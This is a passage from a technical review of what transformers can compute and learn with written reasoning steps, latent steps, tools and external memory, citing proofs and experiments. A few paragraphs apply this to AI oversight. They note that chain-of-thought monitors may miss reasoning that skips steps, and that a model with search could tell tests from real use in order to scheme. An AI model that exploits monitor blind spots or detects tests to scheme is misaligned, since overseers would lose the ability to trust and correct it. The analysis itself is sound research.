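2. Write 0, move right.
3. Write 1, move left.

To produce the fourth token, the network needs the symbol now under the machine's head. One attention head adds up the movements, $+1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so the machine's head is at cell 1. Another finds the latest step at which the machine wrote to cell 1, which is step 2, and retrieves the symbol 0. The machine's state is in the most recent token. A small feed-forward network, the part of a layer that works on one position at a time, then looks up the machine's next action in the table.

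The difficulty is that attention computes averages, not sums. At position $i$ the network gets the cell number $h$ only in the form $h/i$, and the denominator differs from one position to the next, so equal cell numbers look different. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard length. They apply it to the list

$$\left(\tfrac{h}{i},\ \tfrac{1}{i},\ -\tfrac{h}{i},\ -\tfrac{1}{i}\right).$$

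Dividing every entry by $i$ changes the list's length but not its direction, so rescaling removes the $i$. Two lists made this way have an inner product of 1 if their cell numbers are equal, and less than 1 otherwise. Attention can therefore find the matching step by selecting the highest inner product.

A transformer that writes one token per step needs $t$ tokens to simulate a machine that runs for $t$ steps, plus the tokens for the answer. With no limit on the number of tokens, transformers can simulate any Turing machine. Models with external memory can too.

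### What each additional length of chain buys

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved limits in the other direction. An ordinary program can imitate a transformer that writes $t$ tokens. The program has to run the network $n + t$ times, and each run looks back over at most $n + t$ positions, so the total time is roughly $(n+t)^2$. If memory is scarcer than time, the program can instead store only the written tokens and recompute everything else. Writing $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ for the problems that transformers can solve with $t$ written steps, these results give

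$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t + \log n), \qquad \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2),$$

where $\mathsf{TIME}$ and $\mathsf{SPACE}$ contain the problems that Turing machines can solve within the given time or memory, and the tilde means ignoring logarithmic factors.

If the number of steps grows only like $\log n$, the model stays within L. For an input of 1,000 symbols, that is about ten steps. Li and colleagues improved this result by showing that the model stays within TC⁰. If each written token can be 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens, and a circuit can examine them all at once. For each chain, it checks that every token is the one the network would have written after the tokens before it. Only one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer from that chain. In general, $c \log_2 n$ steps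 give $n^c$ possible chains, which is still polynomial in $n$.

With a number of steps proportional to $n$, a transformer can recognise every regular language. These are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading of the input, and the cup problem is one of them. With about $n^2$ steps, a transformer can work out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, which it cannot do in a single pass if standard conjectures hold. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

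Written steps still leave a limit, because a chain of polynomial length cannot solve a problem that no efficient program solves. Learning parity with noise, for example, is widely believed to be hard, and if it is, it would stay hard however the model organised its steps.

Within P, models can solve more problems as their chains get longer. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable number of steps $r(n) \geq n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some problems are solvable with about $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps but not with about $r(n)$. For instance, $n^{1.01}$ steps solve more problems than $n$ steps do. They start from a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems if they have more time. Combined with the simulations above, that theorem shows only that $t^9$ steps solve more problems than $t$ steps do.

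To narrow the gap, they add meaningless symbols to the end of the input, which makes a chain of the same length shorter relative to the input. They can then show that if a small increase in steps never helped, a slightly larger one would not help either, and so on up to $t^9$, which contradicts the first result. The theorem does not depend on any unproved conjecture, but it does not identify a practical task that needs the extra steps, and the method does not work for chains shorter than the input.

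### One token per gate

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using circuits instead of Turing machines. In their construction, the model evaluates a circuit one gate at a time and writes each gate's output as a token. The position encoding, which normally marks a token's place in the text, also holds the type of the next gate and the numbers of the two gates that feed into it. Attention retrieves the outputs of those two gates, and a feed-forward network computes the new one. The model then reads the result as a new input, so the computation for the next gate starts again at the bottom layer, however deep that gate lies in the circuit.

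It follows that a fixed-depth transformer can compute any circuit of size $T$ with about $T$ written steps, and that with polynomially many steps it can solve everything in P/poly. This class is larger than P, but the extra power has little practical meaning, since P/poly allows a different circuit for each input length and requires no method for finding it. It even contains some problems that no program can solve, because the circuits may have the answers built in. Here, too, whoever sets the weights has to know the circuit in advance.

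### How close the assumptions are to real models

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction differs from a standard language model in several ways. Its numbers get more precise as the text gets longer. Its attention is "saturated", meaning that each head averages over only the highest-scoring positions, whereas real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Each layer can also normalise a chosen part of its input separately, and a position cannot attend to itself.

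Multiplying all the scores by a large number can approximate saturated attention, because the highest score then dominates. But in this construction, the differences between the scores shrink as the text grows, so the multiplier would have to become unrealistically large. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) avoid this problem with a construction that uses softmax attention and rounded numbers. Its internal values are only $-1$, 0 and 1, and its scores stay well apart. They calculate that a common 16-bit format would be precise enough for texts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens, while rounding can break earlier constructions on short texts even at 32 bits.

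In exchange, the depth and width of their networks must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the computation's length. This is a reasonable description of practice, since developers do build larger models, and the logarithm of a million is only about 20. But it also weakens the contrast with a single pass, because a network whose depth grows like $\log n$ can recognise every regular language, and so can track the cups, without writing anything.

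Brösamle and Eckstein tested their account by training small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure for Sudoku puzzles. Models that wrote one continuous chain failed once the text became too long. Larger models handled longer texts, as Brösamle and Eckstein's theorem suggests. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, although theorems that rely on growing precision suggest that it would fix the problem. Models of the same size solved very hard puzzles if they could periodically replace their text with a summary. In theory, such a model's text needs room only for what the program it imitates holds in memory at one time, not for a record of every step.

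The claim that written steps add power also depends on the limits for a single pass. These limits are proved for numbers with a fixed number of bits, because tracking five cups is outside AC⁰. For numbers with about $\log n$ bits, they depend on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The 1.7% limit that He and colleagues give for a single pass on their 60-answer problem also depends on this conjecture, because the problem is in NC¹ and a fixed-depth circuit could solve it perfectly if the two classes were equal.

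News reports credit AI systems with two related results, but neither separates TC⁰ from NC¹. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal Claude model proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of the statement that P and NP differ. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two researchers noticed that a November 2026 paper by an OpenAI model contains an argument that general circuits need slightly more than a linear number of gates to check a list for duplicates. Earlier lower bounds for comparable problems were only linear. No one has fully checked this argument by computer yet, and specialists still have to confirm it.

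### How many steps some problems need

Lower bounds on the length of the chain limit how few words a model can reason in. This matters to developers who hope to train models to reason more briefly, and to people who worry about hidden reasoning. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few such bounds are known. One follows from the result about short chains. If $\log n$ steps keep a model within TC⁰, any problem outside TC⁰ needs a number of steps that grows faster than $\log n$.

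Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved much larger bounds for transformers in which each attention head reads only one position, the one with the highest score:

- Parity of $N$ bits needs a number of steps proportional to $N$.
- Computing the middle digit of the product of two $N$-digit binary numbers also needs at least that many. A method based on the Fourier transform writes out the whole product in about $N \log N$ steps.
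- Finding the median of $N$ numbers needs a number of steps proportional to $N$.
- Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links without loops needs about $|E| \log |V|$ steps, where $|E|$ is the number of links and $|V|$ the number of points.

The proof works by fixing some of the input bits so that they attract the attention heads. Each internal value then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits for each written token determines the whole chain, including the answer, while many input bits are still free. Such a short chain therefore cannot compute parity, because changing any one free bit changes the correct answer.

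Filler text does not get around the bound. In this type of transformer, a chain of only dots would have to be longer than any polynomial in $N$ to compute parity. The dots give the network more positions, but they carry no results from one pass to the next. In the accompanying experiments, transformers learned parity on strings of up to 500 bits when the chain gave the running parity after every bit. They also succeeded when it gave the parity after every second or third bit, but generally not with larger gaps.

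These bounds depend heavily on the type of attention. The two-layer transformer that Chiang and Cholak built by hand computes parity with no written steps, because its heads can average over many positions. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether more realistic attention allows much shorter chains that training could find. Their bounds are also worst-case, so a shorter chain might work on most inputs.

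The theorems of He and colleagues cover ordinary attention, but they apply only to tasks that a shallow circuit cannot already solve. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that shallow circuits can reach on it. If a transformer's chain of thought is replaced with text that does not depend on the chain's content, its accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling, however the model was trained. No shallow computation can write a good imitation of the chain, so training cannot compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens.

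This partly supports the view that hidden scheming is limited. If a plan required a computation above the ceiling, the model would have to do part of it in the text. However, the theorems do not require the text to be understandable to people. A monitor that reads the chain in a single pass also has a ceiling. It can check a list of cup positions, where each line follows simply from the one before, but it may miss an error where the chain skips steps that take long reasoning to reconstruct. Nobody has calculated the ceiling for any task that resembles scheming.

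### Steps that are not written in words

Latent reasoning also removes the limit on depth, and it often needs fewer steps than written reasoning. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, explain the difference in terms of circuits. A written token can hold the result of one gate, so the number of written steps grows with the circuit's size. The number of latent steps grows only with the circuit's depth, because a set of internal values can hold the results of many gates at once. To track cups through 1,000 swaps, a sufficiently wide latent model could combine the swaps pairwise in about ten rounds, while a model that writes the cups' order after each swap needs 1,000 lines.

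Xu and Sato prove that a model with $\log^k n$ latent steps can solve all the problems in TC$^k$ and no others. TC$^k$ is the class of circuits like those of TC⁰ but with depth of up to about $\log^k n$. With the same number of written steps, a model can solve only problems in TC$^{k-1}$. Written steps have an advantage in approximate counting, because a model that chooses its tokens at random can estimate the number of solutions to some problems by sampling, even where counting them exactly is intractable. The deterministic latent models that Xu and Sato study cannot always do this.

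A fixed number of latent steps gives no such benefit. He and colleagues point out that a model using them is still a shallow circuit, and so is a model that has learned from written chains to answer without writing. A model gains power only if the number of steps grows with the problem, whether or not people can read them.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The expressivity results refute the third line of the per-pass hardness argument as a general claim. For any $f$ in P, some transformer can compute $f$ by writing out steps, even if no single pass can. They are much weaker evidence about what a particular trained model can do. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their limits apply directly to what transformers can learn, because the limits hold for all transformers, including trained ones. But their positive results show only that suitable weights exist, not that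 training finds them or that a model learns to use its steps effectively.

The gap appears even on small problems. In one of He and colleagues' tasks, a shallow circuit can find the right answer every time, but networks trained to answer at once reached 25% at 128 moves because they learned only the part of the solution that relies on counting. Their experiments with shorter chains suggest the same problem. Networks that recorded the running result only at intervals stayed at chance for every interval tested. Networks of the same depth could follow about 30 moves in one pass, so the networks writing shorter chains should have had more than enough capacity to combine two moves per line.

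Brösamle and Eckstein report that even under their more realistic assumptions, transformers are still hard to train on some of the regular languages they can express. In all of these constructions, someone who already knows the algorithm sets the weights by hand. A model in training has to learn both the right sequence of steps and how to carry out each one, which may be much easier if its training data shows the steps.

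## The view that tools and external memory remove the limit

A model that can call a program does not need to contain the computation the program performs. Writing out steps allows a computation of any length, but the model still has to carry out every step itself, and training has to teach it how. With a code interpreter, it only has to write the program, and with a database or search engine, it only has to make the right request. Proponents conclude that learning-hardness results apply to what a network can hold in its weights and have little bearing on what it can do with tools.

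Several theorems support this view. Each assumes that the model, or whoever sets it up, can already do something, such as write the correct program. How much a theorem proves about a trained model depends mostly on that assumption.

### How a model runs code

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, describe the process in three formulas. Let $q$ be the problem and $h_t$ the text the model has produced so far, including earlier code and results. Then

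$$c_t = f_\theta(q, h_t), \qquad r_t = \mathcal{I}(c_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \cup c_t \cup r_t.$$

The model $f_\theta$ reads the problem and the text so far, then writes a piece of code $c_t$. When the code is complete, the surrounding software pauses the model and passes the code to the interpreter $\mathcal{I}$, which runs it and returns a result $r_t$, such as a number, a table or an error message. The software adds the result to the text, and the model continues. It can use the result in its answer, correct the code if it failed, or write another program.

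The network reads the interpreter's result as additional text. A number takes up the same few tokens whether the interpreter performed one addition or a billion to get it. The interpreter runs between two forward passes, so the network's fixed number of layers does not limit how much the interpreter can compute.

Training does not have to teach the network to do the interpreter's work. Bai and colleagues train their models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They leave the interpreter's output out of the training loss, so gradient descent does not train the network to predict what a program will print. The network learns when to write code and what code to write. A proof that gradient descent cannot learn to predict the output therefore does not apply to this kind of training.

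### Finding 8 hidden bits out of 64

Parity shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a hidden parity depends on 8 of the 64 bits in a string. There are 4,426,165,368 ways to choose the 8 positions, and each is a possible target in the gradient calculation of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. By that calculation, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden positions is typically at most about $G/66{,}500$ in size, and detecting it takes billions of examples. There are about four times as many candidates as in the 30-bit case, where Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' network did no better than chance. There are about 160,000 times as many as for 4 relevant bits out of 30, the hardest case that Barak and colleagues' networks solved.

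A very large training run might still get through 4.4 billion candidates. Doubling both numbers, to 16 bits out of 128, raises the count to about $9 \times 10^{19}$, which is too many for a run of that size.

Gaussian elimination treats the same problem as a set of equations. Let $s_i$ be 1 if position $i$ belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it doesn't. An example with bits $x_1, \dots, x_{64}$ and label $y$ then gives the equation

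$$x_1 s_1 + x_2 s_2 + \dots + x_{64} s_{64} = y \pmod 2.$$

Four bits are enough to see how it works. Suppose the learner has these examples:

- 1100 has label 1, so $s_1 + s_2 = 1$.
- 1110 has label 0, so $s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0$.
- 0110 has label 1, so $s_2 + s_3 = 1$.
- 0011 has label 0, so $s_3 + s_4 = 0$.

Two equal terms cancel modulo 2, so adding the first two equations leaves $s_3 = 1$. The third equation then gives $s_2 = 0$, the first gives $s_1 = 1$, and the last gives $s_4 = 1$. The hidden subset is $\{1, 3, 4\}$.

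A short Python program does this for any number of bits. Each row holds the bits of one example, followed by its label, and the symbol `^` adds two bits modulo 2.

```python
def find_subset(rows, d):
    for col in range(d):
        pivot = next(i for i in range(col, len(rows)) if rows[i][col])
        rows[col], rows[pivot] = rows[pivot], rows[col]
        for i in range(len(rows)):
            if i != col and rows[i][col]:
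                rows[i] = [a ^ b for a, b in zip(rows[i], rows[col])]
    return [i + 1 for i in range(d) if rows[i][d]]
```

With 64 unknowns, the program needs 64 independent equations. A set of 64 random examples provides them only about 29% of the time, because usually at least one equation follows from the others. With 75 examples, the chance of failure is below 1 in 2,000. The program then makes at most 4,736 row additions, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. It doesn't use the fact that only 8 of the bits matter. When 16 of 128 bits matter, it needs about 140 examples.

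### Why the hardness result does not apply

A statistical query learner receives only averages over the data. For example, it can query how often bit 5 and the label are both 1, but the answer is about 25% whether or not bit 5 belongs to the subset. Gaussian elimination adds individual examples together, so the lower bound on the number of queries does not apply to it.

The model learned how to turn a description of a problem into a program earlier, when it was trained by gradient descent on text that included a great deal of code. The program above is the same for all 4.4 billion subsets and contains no information about any of them, so the gradient never had to carry that information. The system receives the examples only when the model is in use, and elimination, not gradient descent, finds the subset from them.

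The weights still do not contain the parity, so the model has to run the program again if it loses the list of positions. But it can predict the labels whenever it recognises the problem as a set of equations modulo 2 and can run code.

### Noisy labels

Wrong labels defeat elimination because adding equations also adds their errors. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $\eta$. The sum of $m$ equations is then correct with probability

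$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2\eta)^m.$$

With 64 unknowns, a solved equation typically combines about 32 of the original ones. At a noise rate of 10%, it is correct 50.04% of the time, barely better than chance.

A program can still solve problems of this size in other ways. It could repeatedly draw 64 examples at random, solve them, and check the solution against the rest of the data. All 64 labels are correct in about one draw in 850, so this soon gives the right answer. For 8 relevant bits, the program could also test all 4.4 billion candidates against a few hundred examples, which takes well under an hour on a modern computer.

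Neither method works for much larger problems. With 1,000 unknown bits, the chance of drawing only correct labels is less than 1 in $10^{45}$. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method in 2000. It chooses examples that cancel many bits at once, so each sum combines fewer examples and accumulates less noise. Its running time still grows roughly as $2^{n/\log n}$ for $n$ bits, and no published algorithm solves the general problem in polynomial time.

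A safety argument based on large instances of noisy parity would therefore still hold if the model could execute code. Anyone making the argument would have to show that the dangerous task contains noisy parity at a size where trying every candidate is too slow. They would also have to rule out other sources of the answer, since a model with a search engine could look up the hidden subset if someone had published it.

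### Solutions that text alone would almost never reach

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) compare a model that writes only text with the same model connected to a tool. They start from a theorem by Wu and colleagues that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can change how likely a model is to write each solution, but cannot make it write a solution that had zero probability before training. Ordinary language models give every text a nonzero probability, so Lin and Xu set a threshold $\varepsilon$ and count only the solutions written with probability $\varepsilon$ or more. They prove that the tool can strictly enlarge this set.

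The set cannot shrink, because the model can always choose not to use the tool. To show that it can grow, they imagine a tool that gives a random string of $m$ bits for each input, and always the same string for the same input. Suppose a solution $y^*$ requires this string. The model with the tool can request it, while the model without it has to guess all $m$ bits. The probabilities are therefore related by

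$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x) \cdot 2^{-m}.$$

For a string of 256 bits, the last factor is about $10^{-77}$, so no amount of sampling would produce the solution by chance.

The proof assumes that $p_{\text{tool}}$ is not negligible, meaning that the model already makes the right request reasonably often. If it made that request once in $10^{20}$ attempts, the tool would be useless in practice. Wu and colleagues' theorem would then also apply to the model with the tool, because reinforcement learning can hardly strengthen a request that the model never makes during training.

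The theorem also does not show that a code interpreter can compute anything that written steps cannot. No short program produces the random strings, so the tool in the proof supplies information that the model lacks. The result therefore describes search engines and databases, to which Lin and Xu informally extend it, better than it describes code interpreters. They offer hash functions such as SHA-256 as a practical counterpart, but a model could compute SHA-256 in written steps if it had enough room and made no mistakes.

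### What a short program saves

In their second theorem, Lin and Xu consider which algorithms a model can carry out within a fixed budget of $B$ tokens, which has to cover the prompt, everything the model writes and everything that passes to and from the tool. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of code, but a model that described every check in words would need many millions. For a system of $n$ linear equations, one call to a standard library replaces a written elimination whose length grows like $n^3$. For any budget, there is a problem size at which the written version no longer fits but the program still does.

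The program above solves the parity problem in eight lines. A model that carried out the elimination in writing, copying out its 75-row table after dealing with each of the 64 columns, would write 312,000 symbols, and a single wrong bit could spoil the answer.

The data also count towards the budget. The 75 examples take up 4,875 symbols, which is manageable, but a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns has a million coefficients. The program uses a constant amount of the budget only if it can read the data from a file, without passing them through the model's text. The theorem compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, but a model without tools may know a shorter method, such as using a formula for the sum of the first $n$ numbers when a program would add them one by one. As before, the proof assumes that the model would write a correct program.

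Programs are easier for people to monitor than written steps. Code is text, so a model that calls an interpreter still reasons through something readable. A reviewer could check an eight-line elimination program far more easily than the same elimination written out in 312,000 symbols. But if the tool is another neural network, a readable request reveals little about the computation that answers it.

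### Sums that the model need not memorise

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) try to measure how much less a model must store when it can use a tool. The model's task is to say whether $a + b = c$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers below $M$. There are about $2M^3$ such statements, or two billion if the numbers have up to three digits. Using an earlier theorem about memorisation, they argue that any training method that gets close to the lowest possible error must store an amount of information about its examples that grows like $M^3$. With a tool that checks sums, the required amount falls to zero.

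The second half of this result assumes most of what it proves, because the theorem presupposes that the model and its tool together already answer every question correctly. If they do, the weights need not depend on the training examples, and the stored information is zero by definition. The model still has to be able to recognize that it should send the sum to the tool and to interpret the reply.

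The first half is also doubtful for addition, because addition follows a short rule. A network whose weights carry out that rule could check every sum without storing any. A training method that started from those weights would make no errors and retain nothing from its examples, even without a tool. The bound makes sense only for a learner that treats each sum as a separate fact. In that case, the tool helps by supplying the rule, which the network could also have learned.

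### Facts in the weights and facts in a database

Some facts do not follow from any rule, such as the birth dates of people chosen at random. For these, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove a firmer limit by counting. A model with $P$ weights of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ possible settings, and each setting can reproduce at most one table of facts. To be able to store any table that lists the attributes $A$ of $N$ people, the model therefore needs

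$$P \ \ge\ \frac{N}{b} \sum_{a \in A} \log_2 |V_a|,$$

where $|V_a|$ is the number of possible values of attribute $a$.

In experiments by Houliston and colleagues, each invented person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to about 31 bits per person. They cite an estimate that language models store about 2 bits per weight in practice. At that rate, storing one person's facts takes about 16 weights, or 4 per fact. The small transformers they trained needed about 8 weights per additional fact to recall 95% of the facts. When they made the facts more predictable, for example by giving members of a family the same address, smaller models were enough.

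A model that can query a database avoids this limit. Houliston and colleagues describe a transformer with at most eight layers that answers questions about any number of people. It finds the attribute in the question, writes the matching query, copies the person's name into it, and then copies the database's reply into its answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes, but not on the number of people or possible values. This works only if the database is correct and the questions follow a fixed pattern.

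This is again a proof that suitable weights exist. Houliston and colleagues state that their definition of learnability leaves out the difficulty of training, and their experiments show why this omission matters. They gave small transformers access to a database during training and then tested them on a new database. With fewer than about 1,000 facts to learn, the transformers memorised the facts and did worse on the new database than a model that always gave the same answer. They learned to use the database properly only when there were more facts. Language models that already had general training learned the query format in fewer than 20 steps, once there were enough facts.

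Looking things up could help a model scheme. A dangerous plan may depend on telling a test from real use, and a model might not be able to do that from the prompt alone, however long it reasons. With a search engine, it could check whether the company in the prompt exists or whether a supposed news event happened. Limits on the network's weights or depth don't rule this out, although the model would have to think of checking.

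### A fixed model with a memory

External memory removes a limit that the theorems about written steps mostly ignore. Those theorems let the text grow as long as the computation requires, but a real model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, observes that a deterministic model with such a limit is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Such a model therefore cannot carry out every algorithm on inputs of every size.

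Schuurmans adds a memory that stores values under names, much like a dictionary. One entry, `op`, holds the next prompt. The software around the model then repeats the same cycle:

1. It fetches the prompt in `op` and fills in any stored values to which the prompt refers.
2. It sends the completed prompt to the model.
3. It looks for assignments in the model's reply, such as a new value for some entry, and stores them.
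4. It returns to the first step, unless `op` contains the word "halt".

Schuurmans used this cycle to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. The machine has only 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. Each state has its own prompt. In state A, for example, the machine always moves right, but it goes to state B after reading a 0 and stays in state A after reading a 1. Suppose it is in state A at cell 42, which contains a 1. The software puts the 1 into the prompt, and the model has to choose between two lines of text depending on whether 1 equals 1. The model writes the line for a 1. The software then stores a 1 in cell 42, moves the position to 43 and keeps the prompt for state A in `op`.

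There are at most 30 combinations of state and symbol, so Schuurmans could check every prompt the model would ever receive. The model was Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model whose weights Schuurmans did not change. The result goes a step beyond the constructions of Merrill and Sabharwal and of Li and colleagues, in which someone sets the weights by hand, because ordinary training produced a network that can take part in any computation.

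But the model contributes very little. It only has to compare two digits and copy the right line, which a table with 30 entries could do. Schuurmans wrote the prompts, and the software handles the memory and moves the position up or down by 1. The result shows that almost any reliable component becomes universal once it has a loop and an unlimited memory. It provides no evidence that the model could have written the prompts, or any other program.

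Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) accept part of this criticism in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They write that the outside software had taken over some of the computation, and they give a construction without a separate memory. The model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads a short stretch at the start of a long string and adds one or two symbols to the end. The stretch then moves forward one symbol. The string works like a queue in which information keeps circulating until the model uses it. With a single set of instructions, the model applied all 2,027 necessary rules correctly.

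This requires more of the model, but it still depends on rules that Schuurmans and colleagues worked out in advance. It also needs an unusual form of text generation. Normally a new token comes directly after the text the model has just read, but here it goes at the end of a string that may be much longer. The software has to track both the model's reading position and the end of the string.

### Learning to use a memory

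Most of these theorems leave out training. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, include it for models that compress everything they have read into a fixed-size internal memory. State space models, a faster alternative to transformers, work this way. Malach and colleagues first prove that, as problems grow, such a model eventually fails at any task whose answers keep getting more varied, such as adding ever longer numbers. Writing out steps does not help, because each step has to pass through the same fixed memory, and a single tool call does not help either.

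They then let the model use an external memory any number of times. The model can move a pointer left or right and read or write one symbol at a time. They prove that with this tool, a simple training method can learn any task a Turing machine can carry out, and that the resulting model also solves problems much longer than those in its training data. A Turing machine has a finite number of state-symbol pairs, so once the training examples have covered nearly all of them, a longer problem mostly repeats situations from training.

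The theorem therefore covers learning as well as the existence of suitable weights, but it relies on two strong assumptions. First, the training method in the proof matches new situations with stored ones. Malach and colleagues expect a similar result for gradient descent, but they do not prove it. Second, the training data must show every movement of the pointer, every symbol read or written and every change of state, so whoever prepares the data must already know an algorithm for the task. In their experiments, the researchers wrote programs to generate such records for addition and other artificial tasks. For a code-repair task, they also collected records from an AI agent that could already do it.

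## The view that the difficulty moves to finding the steps

Most results about written steps and tools take the method of solution as given. Proponents of a third view regard this as the central fact. They hold that written steps turn a hard learning problem into a series of easy ones only if the right steps are available, so the difficulty moves from learning the function to finding a way to split it into steps.

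Altabaa and colleagues report a pattern that fits this view. They tested seven theories of what transformers can do in a single pass against the behaviour of trained models. Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy. The "easy" predictions tended to rest on weights constructed by hand.

On this view, a defender of the per-pass hardness argument can restate its third line to say that nobody shows the model the steps for $f$ during training and that the model does not discover them from rewards. Whether the first part is true depends on what the training data contain.

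### Parity with the steps shown

In step supervision, the training data include the correct intermediate steps as well as the answer. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that this makes hidden parities learnable. The intermediate steps are the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then the parities of pairs of those results, and so on until a single value remains, which is the answer.

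Suppose the eight relevant bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The four pairs have parities 1, 0, 0, 1. Pairing these and taking parities again gives 1, 1, and pairing those gives 0. The training text consists of the whole input followed by these seven labels.

Each label depends on only two earlier symbols, whereas without the labels the answer depends on all the relevant bits at once. This matters because Wies and colleagues' bound on the number of training updates, for a simple recurrent network, grows exponentially with the number of symbols a step depends on but only polynomially with the number of steps. The network reads correct labels during training (a practice called teacher forcing) but has to read its own when in use, so its errors can accumulate. They accumulate slowly, because the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of the seven steps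 fails once in a thousand cases, the answer is wrong at most 0.7% of the time.

The labels reveal the hidden subset piece by piece. If 8 of 64 bits are relevant, a learner that sees only answers has to distinguish among about 4.4 billion subsets. A learner that also sees the labels could test every pair of earlier symbols as an explanation for each label. There are 15,491 pairs in total, and about 20 examples would usually rule out all the wrong ones. But whoever wrote the labels had to know the subset already.

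Wies and colleagues trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018. With 32-bit inputs and no intermediate labels, the network had learned nothing after more than two million training steps. With the labels, it learned the task easily.

The same method covers every function that an ordinary program can compute in polynomial time. One converts the program into a circuit and uses the output of each gate as a label, as in Li and colleagues' construction. Wies and colleagues show that training their recurrent network finds suitable weights if the data contain these labels. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from answers alone. Wies and colleagues leave open how many of the labels are necessary.

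### Why the gradient can detect the steps

Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn any parity in a single gradient update if it is given the correct steps during training. They use the same tree of labels but write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, so a parity becomes a product. For every step, the network must learn which two earlier symbols to attend to, and it starts by attending to all of them equally.

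The gradient for a step with label $x_m$ then contains a term for each pair of earlier symbols $x_a$ and $x_b$, equal to the average of $x_m x_a x_b$ over the examples. For the right pair, this product is 1 in every example. For a wrong pair, it is $+1$ and $-1$ about equally often, so with 100,000 examples its average is typically around 0.003. A single very large update therefore moves the network's attention to the right pair at every step. The theorem requires slightly more than $d^2$ examples for inputs of $d$ bits.

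With the steps, the useful part of the gradient shrinks roughly like $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the number of bits, so for 64 bits it is about 1/4,000. Without the steps, when 32 of the 64 bits are relevant, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset is typically less than a billionth of $G$, the size of the network's response to changes in its weights.

A running parity, which takes in one relevant bit at a time, works for a similar reason. If the parity so far is 0, the next label equals the next relevant bit. So among examples where the parity so far is 0, one input position always matches the next label, while every other position matches it half the time. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) use this format to separate what a transformer can learn from what it can compute. They prove that a one-layer transformer can compute the parities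 they study without any steps, but that training it on answers alone requires exponentially many examples in the number of relevant bits if the network is too small to retain much of the data and sees each example only a fixed number of times. With the running parity written out, the number of examples needed grows almost linearly with input length.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, find a similar contrast using a different method. Their upper bound on the error for the parity of all bits grows linearly with the input's length if the steps are written out and exponentially if they are not. This is weaker evidence, because an upper bound does not show that learning must fail, and theirs assumes an idealised learner that finds particularly stable solutions.

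### When the model has to write its own chain

Teacher forcing hides a problem that appears once the model must build on its own output during training. If the early steps are wrong, later steps receive meaningless inputs, and the gradient carries little information about which symbols they should attend to.

Kim and Suzuki solve this with a consistency check. They also run the network on random, unlabeled input strings. An untrained step averages many symbols to get a result near zero, which it converts to nearly $-1$ on every string. When a step does this, a filter sets the output of the next level of the tree to zero so that the level doesn't learn from meaningless inputs. Training then solves the tree one level at a time. In theory, it needs $\log_2 k$ updates for $k$ relevant bits, or five for 32 bits.

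They tested four versions of the network on 64-bit inputs. The curves for 32 relevant bits show the differences clearly:

- The network that learned only from final answers stopped improving almost immediately.
- The network that wrote its own chain, with correct labels for every step but no filter, improved on the steps but never on the final answer.
- The network with teacher forcing solved the problem.
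- The network that wrote its own chain and used the filter also solved it, in visible stages.

The filter replaces the correct steps only as inputs. The training loss still compares each step the network writes with the true label, so someone has to supply the decomposition. The result is about carrying out known steps reliably and gives no evidence that a network can find them.

### How many examples the steps save

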